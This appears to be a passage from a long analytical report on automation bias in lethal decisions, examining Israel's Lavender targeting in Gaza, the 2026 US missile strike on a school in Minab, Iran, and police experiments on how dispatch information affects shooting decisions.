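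The 3,700 is not a count of deaths. The 37,000 is the peak length of a list, and nobody has published how many of the people on it the army attacked. An error rate for names also leaves out everyone else in the house. To see how much this matters, suppose the army bombed 1,000 of the marked men at home, and each strike killed the man and ten civilian relatives. One officer used a household of this size as an example, but the number of strikes is invented:

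| | 900 men marked correctly | 100 men marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Marked men killed | 900 militants | 100 civilians |
| Relatives killed | 9,000 civilians | 1,000 civilians |

Misidentification accounts for 1,100 of the 10,100 civilian deaths, or 11 percent. A perfect system would have spared those 1,100 people, but the other 9,000 would still have died beside correctly identified men. If soldiers had attacked the same 1,000 men when they were alone outdoors, 100 civilians would have died, all of them misidentified men.

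### Four explanations for the deaths

Too much trust in the software is only one possible cause of the high death toll, and it is the only one that counts as automation bias. The others are decisions that commanders could have made with any method of finding targets. The IDF's records could tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Reported evidence |
|---|---|---|
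| Officers trusted the machine too much | Approvals despite signs in the file that the person was a civilian, or checks that officers skipped against the rules | B. stopped checking once Lavender seemed reliable, and some soldiers attacked without confirmation |
| Commanders set a low threshold | Daily settings, with more civilians among the targets whenever the threshold fell | B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets |
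| Commanders accepted many civilian deaths | Written limits, and estimates before each strike that match the number killed | An order allowed strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk |
| The number of strikes grew | Deaths that rise in step with strikes, with deaths per strike unchanged | The army attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days |

B. said that Lavender had proven itself, and that he trusted it more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. His checks lapsed as the system kept being right, much as the American artillery targeter came to click "accept" without looking. But the officers also knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong, and said that their superiors wanted them to treat its output as an order. Officers who obeyed may not have trusted the system, which would fit the distrust of software that Israeli personnel showed in the experiment.

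The case for excessive trust is stronger among senior commanders. Reports to them did not show whether a target came from a person or an algorithm, according to the *Washington Post* investigation in the NZ Herald. They therefore could not choose to trust the software's recommendations less. An internal audit had already found one of the language tools less accurate than a human officer.

Lack of staff does not seem to explain the short checks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's claim that its targeting staff work "day and night". With enough analysts, even a long list can be reviewed carefully. The *Post* reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the unit that produced targets. If a third of them were on duty at any time, the unit had 84,000 working hours in the first 35 days, or about an hour and a half for each of the 37,000 names and 15,000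 targets attacked. Many of the soldiers must have had other duties, but even a tenth of that time would allow almost ten minutes per case. Another officer defended the short checks as a deliberate choice, because he thought junior militants did not justify the manpower.

**A low threshold.** The evidence for a low threshold comes mostly from B., who said that superiors kept shouting for more targets. He also said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence staff. Lowering a threshold adds the least certain names, and the average accuracy of the whole list can hide how uncertain they are. If the 20,000 highest-scoring people were 97 percent correct, the remaining 17,000 could be only 82 percent correct and the whole list would still average 90. The explanation is plausible but remains unconfirmed without a log of the daily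 settings, which would confirm or refute it.

The evidence is best on how many civilian deaths the Israeli military was willing to accept. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select targets, according to a Reuters summary published by the Pakistani news site Nukta. It found that an order issued just after 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Political Wire quotes the newspaper's finding that the order "had no precedent in Israeli military history". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the military also removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day. According to The Forward, the army confirmed to the *Times* that it had changed its rules of engagement but said that it had followed the law.

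The deaths fit this explanation too. Airwars had documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that Israel's own military data imply that 83 percent of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians. If identification errors at the reported rate had been the only problem, about one in ten of the dead would have been civilians. The 83 percent figure covers every kind of attack, including ground fighting, not only strikes on Lavender's targets.

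The IDF's own figures support volume as an explanation. It attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, compared with between 5,266 and 6,231 in the 51 days of the 2014 war. According to an Israeli newspaper account cited by Ben Daniel, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked at a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Software removed that limit by supplying thousands more, and Ben Daniel argues that accuracy did not then restrain the strikes.

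But the number of targets cannot explain the whole increase. In 2014, 20 families in Gaza lost ten or more members. If such losses had grown in proportion to the number of targets, between 48 and 57 families would have lost that many by 11 November 2023. According to UN data cited by +972, at least 312 did. Relatives who had fled to the same house may account for part of the difference, and so may the change in rules. The air force's chief of staff confirmed that it had also stopped firing small warning strikes at roofs "where there is an enemy".

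The acceptance of civilian deaths is therefore the best-supported explanation, followed by the number of targets, and each multiplies the effect of the other. The software probably contributed mainly by increasing the number of targets. It was not essential even for that, because 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. Former officers said the army bombed such buildings to put pressure on civilians and needed only some link to Hamas on one floor to justify it.

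Some critics say these deaths were not mistakes. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional, which the IDF denies. The testimony is strong evidence that officers foresaw many of the deaths but weaker evidence that they wanted them, although several of Abraham's witnesses spoke of a mood of revenge. Whether officers wanted the deaths or only foresaw them, better training against automation bias would have saved few of the families.

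### Could such software improve checking?

The IDF argues that its tools make targeting more accurate because they let analysts compare more sources than they could by hand. Israeli legal writers add that legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers still review proposed targets, and that only a commander can order a strike.

The first argument has some merit. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and a second program that checked who was holding the phone could catch that error. The army apparently had one, since a soldier told the *Post* that facial recognition software compared photographs of people inside their homes with known images of Hamas members, and that the matches seemed accurate. But correctly identifying a man does not establish that the law allows an attack on him, and the soldier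 said some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that these people were still active in Hamas.

The benefit also depends on what an army does with the time it saves. In Gaza the army halved the human confirmation it required just as the number of targets rose. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who thinks Western armies must adopt AI to keep up with rivals such as China, told the *Post* that in his view AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not its quality. RUSI concludes that the IDF used its tools more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The IDF could answer with figures comparing error rates with and without the software, but its public explanation contains none.

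### Proportionality by numbers

Legal scholars are increasingly concerned about how software affects proportionality judgements. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (Dorsey, 2025) traces the habit of reducing targeting decisions to numbers from the Vietnam War to present-day AI. Dorsey argues that relying too much on computed figures can displace the contextual judgement the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. She also insists that an attacker must exhaust all precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. On that view, a commander who could wait for a man to leave his family's house should do so, even if the expected deaths are below the limit.

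A fixed limit on civilian deaths is hard to reconcile with the legal test of proportionality, which compares the expected harm with the advantage of a particular attack. If the limit is 15 civilians for any junior militant, the same number applies to a rocket engineer and a cook. One of Abraham's witnesses said proportionality "did not exist" in practice.

Armies set limits on expected civilian deaths before they had AI, and the harm comes less from having a limit than from what it permits. A US general told a defence magazine that the limit for a strike on a low-level Islamic State commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Hard cases therefore went to a more senior officer in the American system, whereas mid-ranking Israeli officers, according to the witnesses, could approve them without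 asking anyone.

Dorsey and Bo are more worried about the software itself, because speed, system errors and cognitive bias can together distort human oversight. Rehak and the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock go further in a June 2026 paper, which they discuss in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. They argue that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law, since everyone in Gaza receives a score and everyone above the threshold becomes a target. That conclusion follows if officers treated a high score as enough to make someone a target, as Abraham's witnesses say they did. Lavender's use would be much easier to defend if analysts treated the score only as a lead and investigated each person afresh, as the IDF maintains.

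## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 157 people, most of them children. Israeli commanders had foreseen and accepted many of the deaths in Gaza, but anonymous US officials said the attackers in Minab mistook the school for part of the naval base next door because their records still listed it as part of the base. People made that error in the records and left it uncorrected for about ten years. AI-enabled software probably made the error more likely to lead to a strike, but the Pentagon has not published the inquiry that could show how.

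### The morning of the attack

The most detailed public record comes from Airwars (2026), which collected witness accounts and the names of the dead. The school had two floors, with boys on the ground floor and girls above. Air strikes had begun elsewhere in Iran that morning, and from about 11 am staff phoned parents to say that the school was closing. The first missile hit at about 11:20. A second struck the prayer room, where staff had gathered pupils for safety. One teacher said it came less than a minute after the first. Nasim Neyestani, a teacher, had phoned the parents of her 22 pupils. Fourteen of the children left in time, but she and the other eight were killed.

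Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts three missiles, and estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

The school was almost certainly targeted rather than hit by a stray missile. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack directly struck the school and 12 structures in the adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. According to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, two people briefed on the early findings of the US inquiry said that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had created coordinates for the strike from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

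Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran until officials described preliminary findings that contradicted him to reporters, including some at The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026).

In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. This was the nearest thing to an official admission, and he still called the place "the girl's school that is an active IRGC base".

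### How many people died

Early counts ran higher than later ones, and some reports turned a total for all the dead into a number of children.

| When | Who gave the figure | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Governor of Minab | 51 pupils |
| 1 March | Iranian education ministry | 149 pupils |
| Early March | Iranian state media | 168 in all, or 168 children and 14 teachers |
| By 12 March | Iranian authorities, to the *New York Times* | At least 175 |
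| 9 April | Prosecutor of Minab County | 156, including 120 pupils |
| By October | A UN mission | 157 |
| October | Airwars | At least 157, including 123 children |

The *New York Times* and Human Rights Watch (2026) relayed the figure of 175 to English-speaking readers. The UN figure comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026), the early numbers were hard to check because foreign media need explicit permission to report outside Tehran and the agency could not reach the site.

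The later death tolls are more reliable. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies, so they may have counted some people twice. The prosecutor revised the official total from 168 to 156 after DNA tests, and his government had no obvious reason to want a lower number. Airwars reached a similar figure by a different method, including a name in its minimum only if a source other than the government supports it. The prosecutor's total includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child of six months.

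The prosecutor counted 73 boys among the 120 dead pupils, though many reports call the building a girls' school. The official breakdowns were inconsistent. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites an announcement by the judiciary's news agency of "at least 110" dead schoolchildren, but the 66 boys and 54 girls it listed add up to 120.

### How the school stayed on the target list

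Reporters have pieced together the history of the database entry mostly from satellite images and anonymous officials:

- 2013. Satellite images show the school building and the base inside one compound.
- 2016. By this time a fence separates the two, and the school has its own entrance.
- 2018. Coloured walls are visible from space. Later images show playground markings. The school's website carries dozens of photographs of its pupils, and a local business directory lists it.
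- 2019. A US analyst notices the changes and records them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool has no link to the official target database, as The Decoder reports from the *Los Angeles Times*.
- After 2019. Reviewers examine the site several times and keep it on the list. A letter to the defence secretary from Senator Kaine's office complains that the military "revalidated" the school as a legitimate target.
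- Early 2026. Officials add hundreds of new locations to the lists of possible targets, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Senior commanders receive messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list is years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams relays from CNN. They go ahead without the checks.
- 28 February. The United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

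Most accounts attribute the strike to "outdated intelligence", which can mean either old images or an outdated description of the target. The *New York Times* reported that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least three years. If the report is right, the images available to reviewers already showed a separate building with its own entrance, and it was mainly the description that was out of date. The analyst who raised concerns in 2019 drew the right conclusion from evidence of about the same age. Newer images would have helped, but someone would still have had to examine them without assuming that the label was correct.

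Nobody corrected the label, partly because the system did not require anyone to recheck it. A former senior defence official said that specialised analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, under several layers of oversight, and may not review it again until commanders consider a strike (*Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a *Guardian* report reposted by Reader Supported News). Iran's navy was also a low priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). Trump then made the navy one of the war's main targets, which made a neglected part of the database important.

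The fault affected more than one entry. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have no connection to the official target database, and that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The strike cell in Kabul likewise did not know that it was watching an aid office.

### The warnings that commanders passed over

CNN's July 2026 report about the warnings describes a decision made shortly before the attack, as well as years of neglect. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. These sources are anonymous, and Central Command did not answer The New Arab's questions.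 A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which is compatible with the sources' account.

The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to decide because an aircraft was approaching. At Minab, the commanders' lack of time came mainly from their own plan, because the United States and Israel started the war and the naval base could not move. They could have checked the records in the weeks before the first strike, even if they feared losing surprise or thought ships and men would leave the base once an attack was expected.

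The time needed for the checks depends on how many entries carried a warning, which no official has disclosed. If, for example, 600 of the first 1,000 targets did and each took an analyst two hours to check, the work would have taken 1,200 hours, or two days for 50 analysts on 12-hour shifts. It could have taken much longer if each check required new satellite images or a search through several databases. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

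A general warning about age is also easy to dismiss. Most old records of military bases are probably still correct, because bases seldom turn into schools. A commander who sees the same alert beside hundreds of targets learns little about which ones are wrong. The decision is easier to understand in that light, but it was still not a good one, because re-vetting was meant to find the few wrong entries among the many correct ones.

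### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven is the US military's main targeting software. Palantir built it on top of Gotham, an older product that police forces also use. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, written for the news site Semafor, gives the clearest account of its functions:

- It brings satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data into one program.
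- It can suggest possible targets and help staff decide which to strike first.
- It compares ways of attacking a target, including the fuel and munitions each would need.
- It lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging items on a screen.

The former defence official in the *Guardian* report says that intelligence agencies also build their target databases on Maven. Analysts may therefore store a building's record in the same system that later suggests the building to a commander as a target.

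Maven also uses Claude, a large language model made by the US company Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) nonetheless conclude in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, based on Central Command's use of Claude, that AI is "now at the heart of American warfighting".

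The software helped sustain a very fast campaign. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Five people told the *Post* that the Israeli military also used Maven. O'Connor (2026) reports in a Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the number of targets struck had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month. In July Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, although Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, the military gained less from its haste than it expected, which weakens the case for ignoring the warnings.

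None of this establishes what Maven did with the school. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. That could mean two things:

- The software analysed images and other data, and classified the school as a military building by itself.
- The software picked out the existing entry for the naval base and placed it high on the list for the first day.

The second case, in which the software repeated a human error rather than introducing a new one, fits the history of the entry much better, because the US military had classified the building as a naval facility long before 2026. Given the stated aims of the war, software that ranks targets by military value would likely have put a naval base near the top. The recommendation would then have looked like new support for the target, even though it was based on the same old record.

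### Semafor's account and Bloomberg's

Semafor's report of 18 March attributes the strike to human error. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the base was a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff select in advance, and had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades. On this account, the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets and did not need it to find a fixed base. Analysts missed changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

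Bloomberg's September report relies on officials familiar with the unpublished Pentagon inquiry's findings. Chennamkulath (2026) summarises their account in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, for the New Indian Express. The inquiry found a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. At least some analysts had recognised the changes at the school, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

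Both reports trace the error to a record that people made and failed to correct, and neither describes a machine mistaking the school for a military site. They also do not disagree about who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, has said he believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but this does not rule out a role for the software, because automation bias requires a person to accept a machine's output. Witnesses before Congress similarly warned in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

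The reports do differ over whether software made the error more likely to end in an attack. An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose that 1 percent of the entries on a target list describe buildings that have since become civilian:

| | Slow campaign | Fast campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in the first day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Entries that are now civilian | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that reviewers miss one | 30% | 60% |
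| Civilian buildings struck, on average | 0.3 | 6 |

The records are equally bad in both columns, and with perfect records neither campaign would hit any civilian buildings, so it is fair to blame the people who kept the database. But the fast campaign hits twenty times as many civilian buildings, because it has ten times as many targets and hurried review doubles the number again. It is therefore also fair to blame the pace and whatever made it possible. Semafor's account explains why the school was on the target list, and Bloomberg's may explain why nobody removed it.

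Albergotti partly accepts this. He writes that automation could make "deadly errors at scale" and that reviewers may approve targets without enough time to vet them. He also compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, where a few shocking crashes can obscure a better average record. The comparison would be stronger if the military published error rates for strikes with and without AI, which it has not done.

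Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight than Semafor's on what happened in February 2026, because they had reportedly seen or heard the results of an investigation that interviewed the service members involved. Much of Semafor's account describes normal practice. Albergotti reports that reviewers "would have" looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a closer look. His article also appeared before CNN reported on the warnings. The changes his sources called subtle included a wall and a second entrance, which an analyst had noticed in 2019.

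The phrase "heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems" could mean that reviewers accepted recommendations without checking them, or only that staff did nearly all their work inside Maven. Former officials told O'Connor something in between. They thought the AI-supported systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

The attack might have happened even without the software. The base was a fixed target in a war against Iran's navy, and in 2003 a large enough staff could have taken the same entry from the same database. But the timing of this attack made it far deadlier. Parents were already collecting their children when the missiles arrived. A slower campaign that reached Minab on the second day would have destroyed the same building because of the same error, but probably with hardly anyone inside. This delay is only a possibility,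 because nobody has reported where the base would have ranked on a shorter list of targets for the first day.

### What automation bias would mean in this case

In Minab, people could have relied too much on at least three machine outputs, and the evidence for each is different.

One is the label in the database, which reviewers clearly trusted too much. But a person wrote that label, and the machine only stored and displayed it, as the Aegis screens on the Vincennes displayed the label "F-14" that an operator had entered. Someone who trusts an old paper file makes the same mistake. The screen might still have contributed, because a symbol on a current digital map gives no sign of its age, and reviewers might have been warier of a yellowed folder from 2013. That is plausible, but no one has reported evidence for it.

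Another is Maven's recommendation. A reviewer who saw that the software favoured the target might have treated this as a second opinion and checked less. This would be an error of commission in the strict sense. Whether it happened depends on what the reviewers saw and did. The inquiry could look for it in several ways:

- It could compare how long reviewers spent on targets that Maven had recommended and on those that people had proposed.
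- It could check whether anyone opened recent images of the school before approving it.
- It could ask whether reviewers knew that the recommendation and the database entry had a common source.

The alerts were a third output. Reportedly, they correctly flagged the intelligence as old and commanders overrode them, which does not fit automation bias. It does not fit algorithm aversion well either, because CNN's sources describe the commanders as hurried rather than doubtful of the alerts. They seem to have followed the software when it supplied targets and disregarded it when following it would have meant delay. Training people to be sceptical of machines would not correct that preference, and might strengthen it by giving them a reason to dismiss the next alert.

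The analysts and officers further down the line may also have made an error of omission by assuming that the system would have flagged a school if one were there. Maven could not flag what the 2019 note contained, because the note was in another tool. Feldstein warned O'Connor that when software does most of the work of combining intelligence, a flaw in its design can cause "outsized problems". Someone who believes that one screen shows everything has no reason to phone a colleague who has access to a separate database.

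On the public evidence, automation bias may have contributed to the approval but cannot have been the root cause of the error. An explanation from Larry Lewis, a civilian-harm analyst who formerly advised the Pentagon, fits the facts better. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

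### Would an AI checker have caught it?

Albergotti suggests that AI could have prevented the attack, because a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school. Technically, this is very likely. Reuters reporters found the website, the business listing and the playground markings within two weeks, and a language model with web access could have searched for every address on the list in a few hours. The roughly 60 percent accuracy that Air Force Times repeats for Maven is little evidence of how well such a check would work, because it measures object recognition in images.

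According to Albergotti's sources, the military already had computer vision software that can compare old and new images of a site and mark the changes. But staff commonly used it only after a human reviewer had noticed an anomaly. Reviewers who trusted the label had no reason to ask for the comparison that would have shown that the label was wrong. The optional vetting step in US targeting doctrine has the same weakness.

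Running the comparison on every target would remove this weakness but produce false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian, and that the checker flags 9 of them along with 5 percent of the other 990. Staff would receive about 59 alerts, of which 9 would be correct. Such a high share of false alarms would be deadly in a system that proposes targets, but in a checker each one takes up only an analyst's time. At two hours per alert, the work would take about 120 hours, a tenth of the time needed to re-vet the 600 old entries in the earlier example. The alerts would also be more informative, because "this building has a playground and a school website" is harder to dismiss than "this record is old".

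Even so, the checker would have had to meet conditions that the existing tools did not. It would have needed sources other than the target database, because that database would only have confirmed the label. Its finding would have had to reach the official record, which the analyst's note of 2019 never did, and someone would have had to be obliged to act on it. An analyst had already noticed the changes at the Minab site, and an automatic alert had flagged the data as old. A third warning might also have had no effect if commanders were free to bypass it for speed.

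Such a checker would also protect some civilians better than others. Schools and clinics have signs, websites and playgrounds, but a family home next to a base usually has none of these. If the AI finds no problem, a reviewer may assume the home is military.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This suggests that the military also thinks the tool could have helped.

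### The unpublished inquiry

Associated Press (2026) quotes an official who said that the US military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school. By 11 March, two sources had told Reuters (2026) that the officials preparing the targets appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. The same week, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report that the military had opened a formal investigation and would interview everyone from the planners to those who fired.

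Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN article from July, that the military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Staff completed the first two within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, DIA analysts usually study all available images and intelligence, but commanders had still not ordered this stage in early July. One US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced it. CNN's other sources said the two could have run at the same time, and suspected that leaders wanted to avoid an embarrassing result. A year earlier, a DIA assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost his job.

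The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it and allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews had revealed. US forces were still bombing Iran, and the officers choosing targets could have used the findings to look for other outdated entries.

Nobody outside the military can tell whether other US strikes also harmed civilians. Cooper told Congress in May that he and his staff had spent a weekend examining 39 reported incidents of civilian harm and linked only Minab to a US strike. A weekend is a short time for that work, since the inquiry into Minab alone had already taken more than two months. Trump was asked in July whether he would release the findings, and he said he would have to speak to the generals. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

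Amnesty International found that the United States broke international humanitarian law by failing to take all feasible precautions. EconoTimes reported that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In December, Iran's state broadcaster Press TV reported that a lawsuit had been filed (*Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice*, 2026).

The legal test is what the attackers could reasonably have known, so the dispute over the warnings matters more than the dispute over AI. An officer who approved the target in good faith, relying on a record that several reviews had confirmed, could argue that the mistake was honest and reasonable. That argument is much weaker for a commander who had read that the records needed checking and chose not to wait. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, calls the decision to proceed "inexcusable". Some international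 courts have accepted recklessness as enough for criminal intent. Ignoring a known risk to save time is closer to recklessness than anything the inspector general reported about Kabul. A prosecutor would still have to show who received the warnings, and whether they covered the Minab entry or only the target list in general.

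## Police shootings, dispatch information and automated gun alerts

The commanders who approved the Minab strike could have spent weeks checking their records, but a police officer who thinks someone is pulling out a gun has a second or two to decide. What the officer already expects to see therefore matters a great deal. That expectation often comes from a dispatcher, and now sometimes from a camera or microphone with detection software. In a simulator experiment, a false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man holding a phone. In October 2025, a false alarm from a camera system led police in Maryland to point guns at a group of teenagers, though nobody fired. Human reviewers had already cancelled the alarm.

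### Mistaking a harmless object for a gun

In 1999 four New York police officers ordered Amadou Diallo, a Black man, not to move. When he reached into his pocket, they fired 41 shots, hitting him 19 times. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that Diallo was unarmed and that all four officers were later acquitted. His death was part of the reason psychologists developed the shooter task, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot?*.

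*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) first described the task, a simple video game. Pictures of young men appear against backgrounds such as parks and city streets. Half of the men are Black and half are white, and some hold guns while others hold harmless objects. The player must quickly decide whether each man is armed and shoot only those who are.

In a shooting game experiment, white players were faster to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and faster to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was white. When the researchers shortened the time limit, the players' mistakes showed the same bias. *Police Officer's Dilemma*, the University of Colorado Boulder laboratory's summary of its own work, calls the evidence of racial bias robust. *Dispatch Information and Police Use of Force* (Johnson, 2017) also says that such studies typically find a bias towards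 shooting unarmed Black men.

Correll's group found that police officers, like civilians, responded more slowly when a picture contradicted the stereotype, but race had less influence on whether officers shot. The researchers concluded that training may improve the final decision without changing how fast people process what they see. Students who practised the task gave similar results.

James, James and Vila (2016) found the opposite racial pattern when they tested 80 patrol officers in much more realistic simulators. The officers showed clear signs of implicit bias against Black people, but they were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. The researchers say this challenges the assumption that implicit bias determines what officers do.

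Both results can be right. A stereotype may affect a split-second choice between two buttons, while a longer scenario gives officers time to correct for it, or even overcorrect. The officers in the simulator also knew that researchers were watching, at a time when police shootings of Black Americans were in the news. Neither method shows how the same officers would behave on the street.

### What a dispatcher's words do

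Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested the effect of information that officers receive before they arrive. Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, reports a randomised experiment with 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* gives the fullest account of the design. The officers came from 18 agencies in two states and had served for 11 years on average. Each went through the same steps:

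1. The officer heard a dispatcher describe a possible trespass by a white man who was peering into the windows of a house.
2. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. Another third heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone.
3. A video showed a man who matched the description, facing the officer with a hand in his jacket pocket.
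4. After a few seconds he whipped out either a phone, which he pointed as if to film, or a handgun, which he pointed as if to shoot. The officer had to decide at once whether to fire a laser pistol.

| Last information from the dispatcher | Shot the man with a phone | Shot the man with a gun |
|---|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| Nothing about an object | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

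Each percentage in the middle column is based on only about 50 officers, because half of each group saw the gun. Even so, the effect is too large to be chance. The false report of a gun raised the rate of wrong shootings by 34 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

Officers warned of a gun were no better at recognising a real one, because every officer shot the armed man with or without the warning. Taylor noticed that officers who expected a phone fired much later when a gun appeared, a delay that could get an officer killed on a real street. He did not formally measure the delay.

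In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a University of Colorado Denver press release, Taylor concludes that officers do not always err on the side of their own safety, contrary to what others had supposed. The report of a phone cut the rate of wrong shootings from 28 to 6 percent. If officers always erred on the side of their own safety, the report should have made little difference, because an officer who fears for his life can't rely on it.

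The officers seemed unaware that the dispatcher's report had influenced them. Taylor told the *Inlander*, a newspaper in Spokane, Washington, that they often explained their decision by the way the man's hand came out of his pocket. None of them mentioned the dispatcher. Asking an officer after a shooting whether the dispatcher's report played a part would therefore reveal little.

The 28 percent figure is not an error rate for ordinary police work. The man in the video thrust a phone at the officer as if aiming a pistol, which few people do. Half of the men in the videos had guns, and officers in a firearms simulator expect to need their own. The comparison between the three groups is much more reliable than any single percentage, because all three faced the same man under the same conditions.

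### Was it wrong to believe the dispatcher?

Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias. The officers who shot the man may have mistaken his phone for a gun much as the crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a descending F-14.

But some of the effect may be reasonable. An officer who knows that reports of guns are usually right should be quicker to conclude that a dark object is a gun. In the experiment, the reports were right only half the time, like the robot's advice in the drone study, but the officers had no way to know this. The experiment shows how strongly they relied on the dispatcher. It can't show whether they relied on the dispatcher too much, because it did not measure how often such reports are right in real life.

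Officers can kill someone by mistake even when they had good reason to expect a threat. Taylor cites a case in which dispatchers sent officers to a man "brandishing a knife", and the first officer to arrive killed a man who approached with a pen. In another, officers looking for an elderly man with a revolver shot him dead when he pulled a wooden crucifix from his pocket.

A similar effect appears in the field. Jessica Gillooly, who studies emergency call-takers, found that an officer at the scene is about 42 percentage points more likely to code a call about mental health or a public assault as high priority if the dispatch centre had done so (quoted in Council on Criminal Justice, 2024). Some of this agreement may reflect calls that were in fact urgent, and coding a call as high priority is very different from deciding to shoot.

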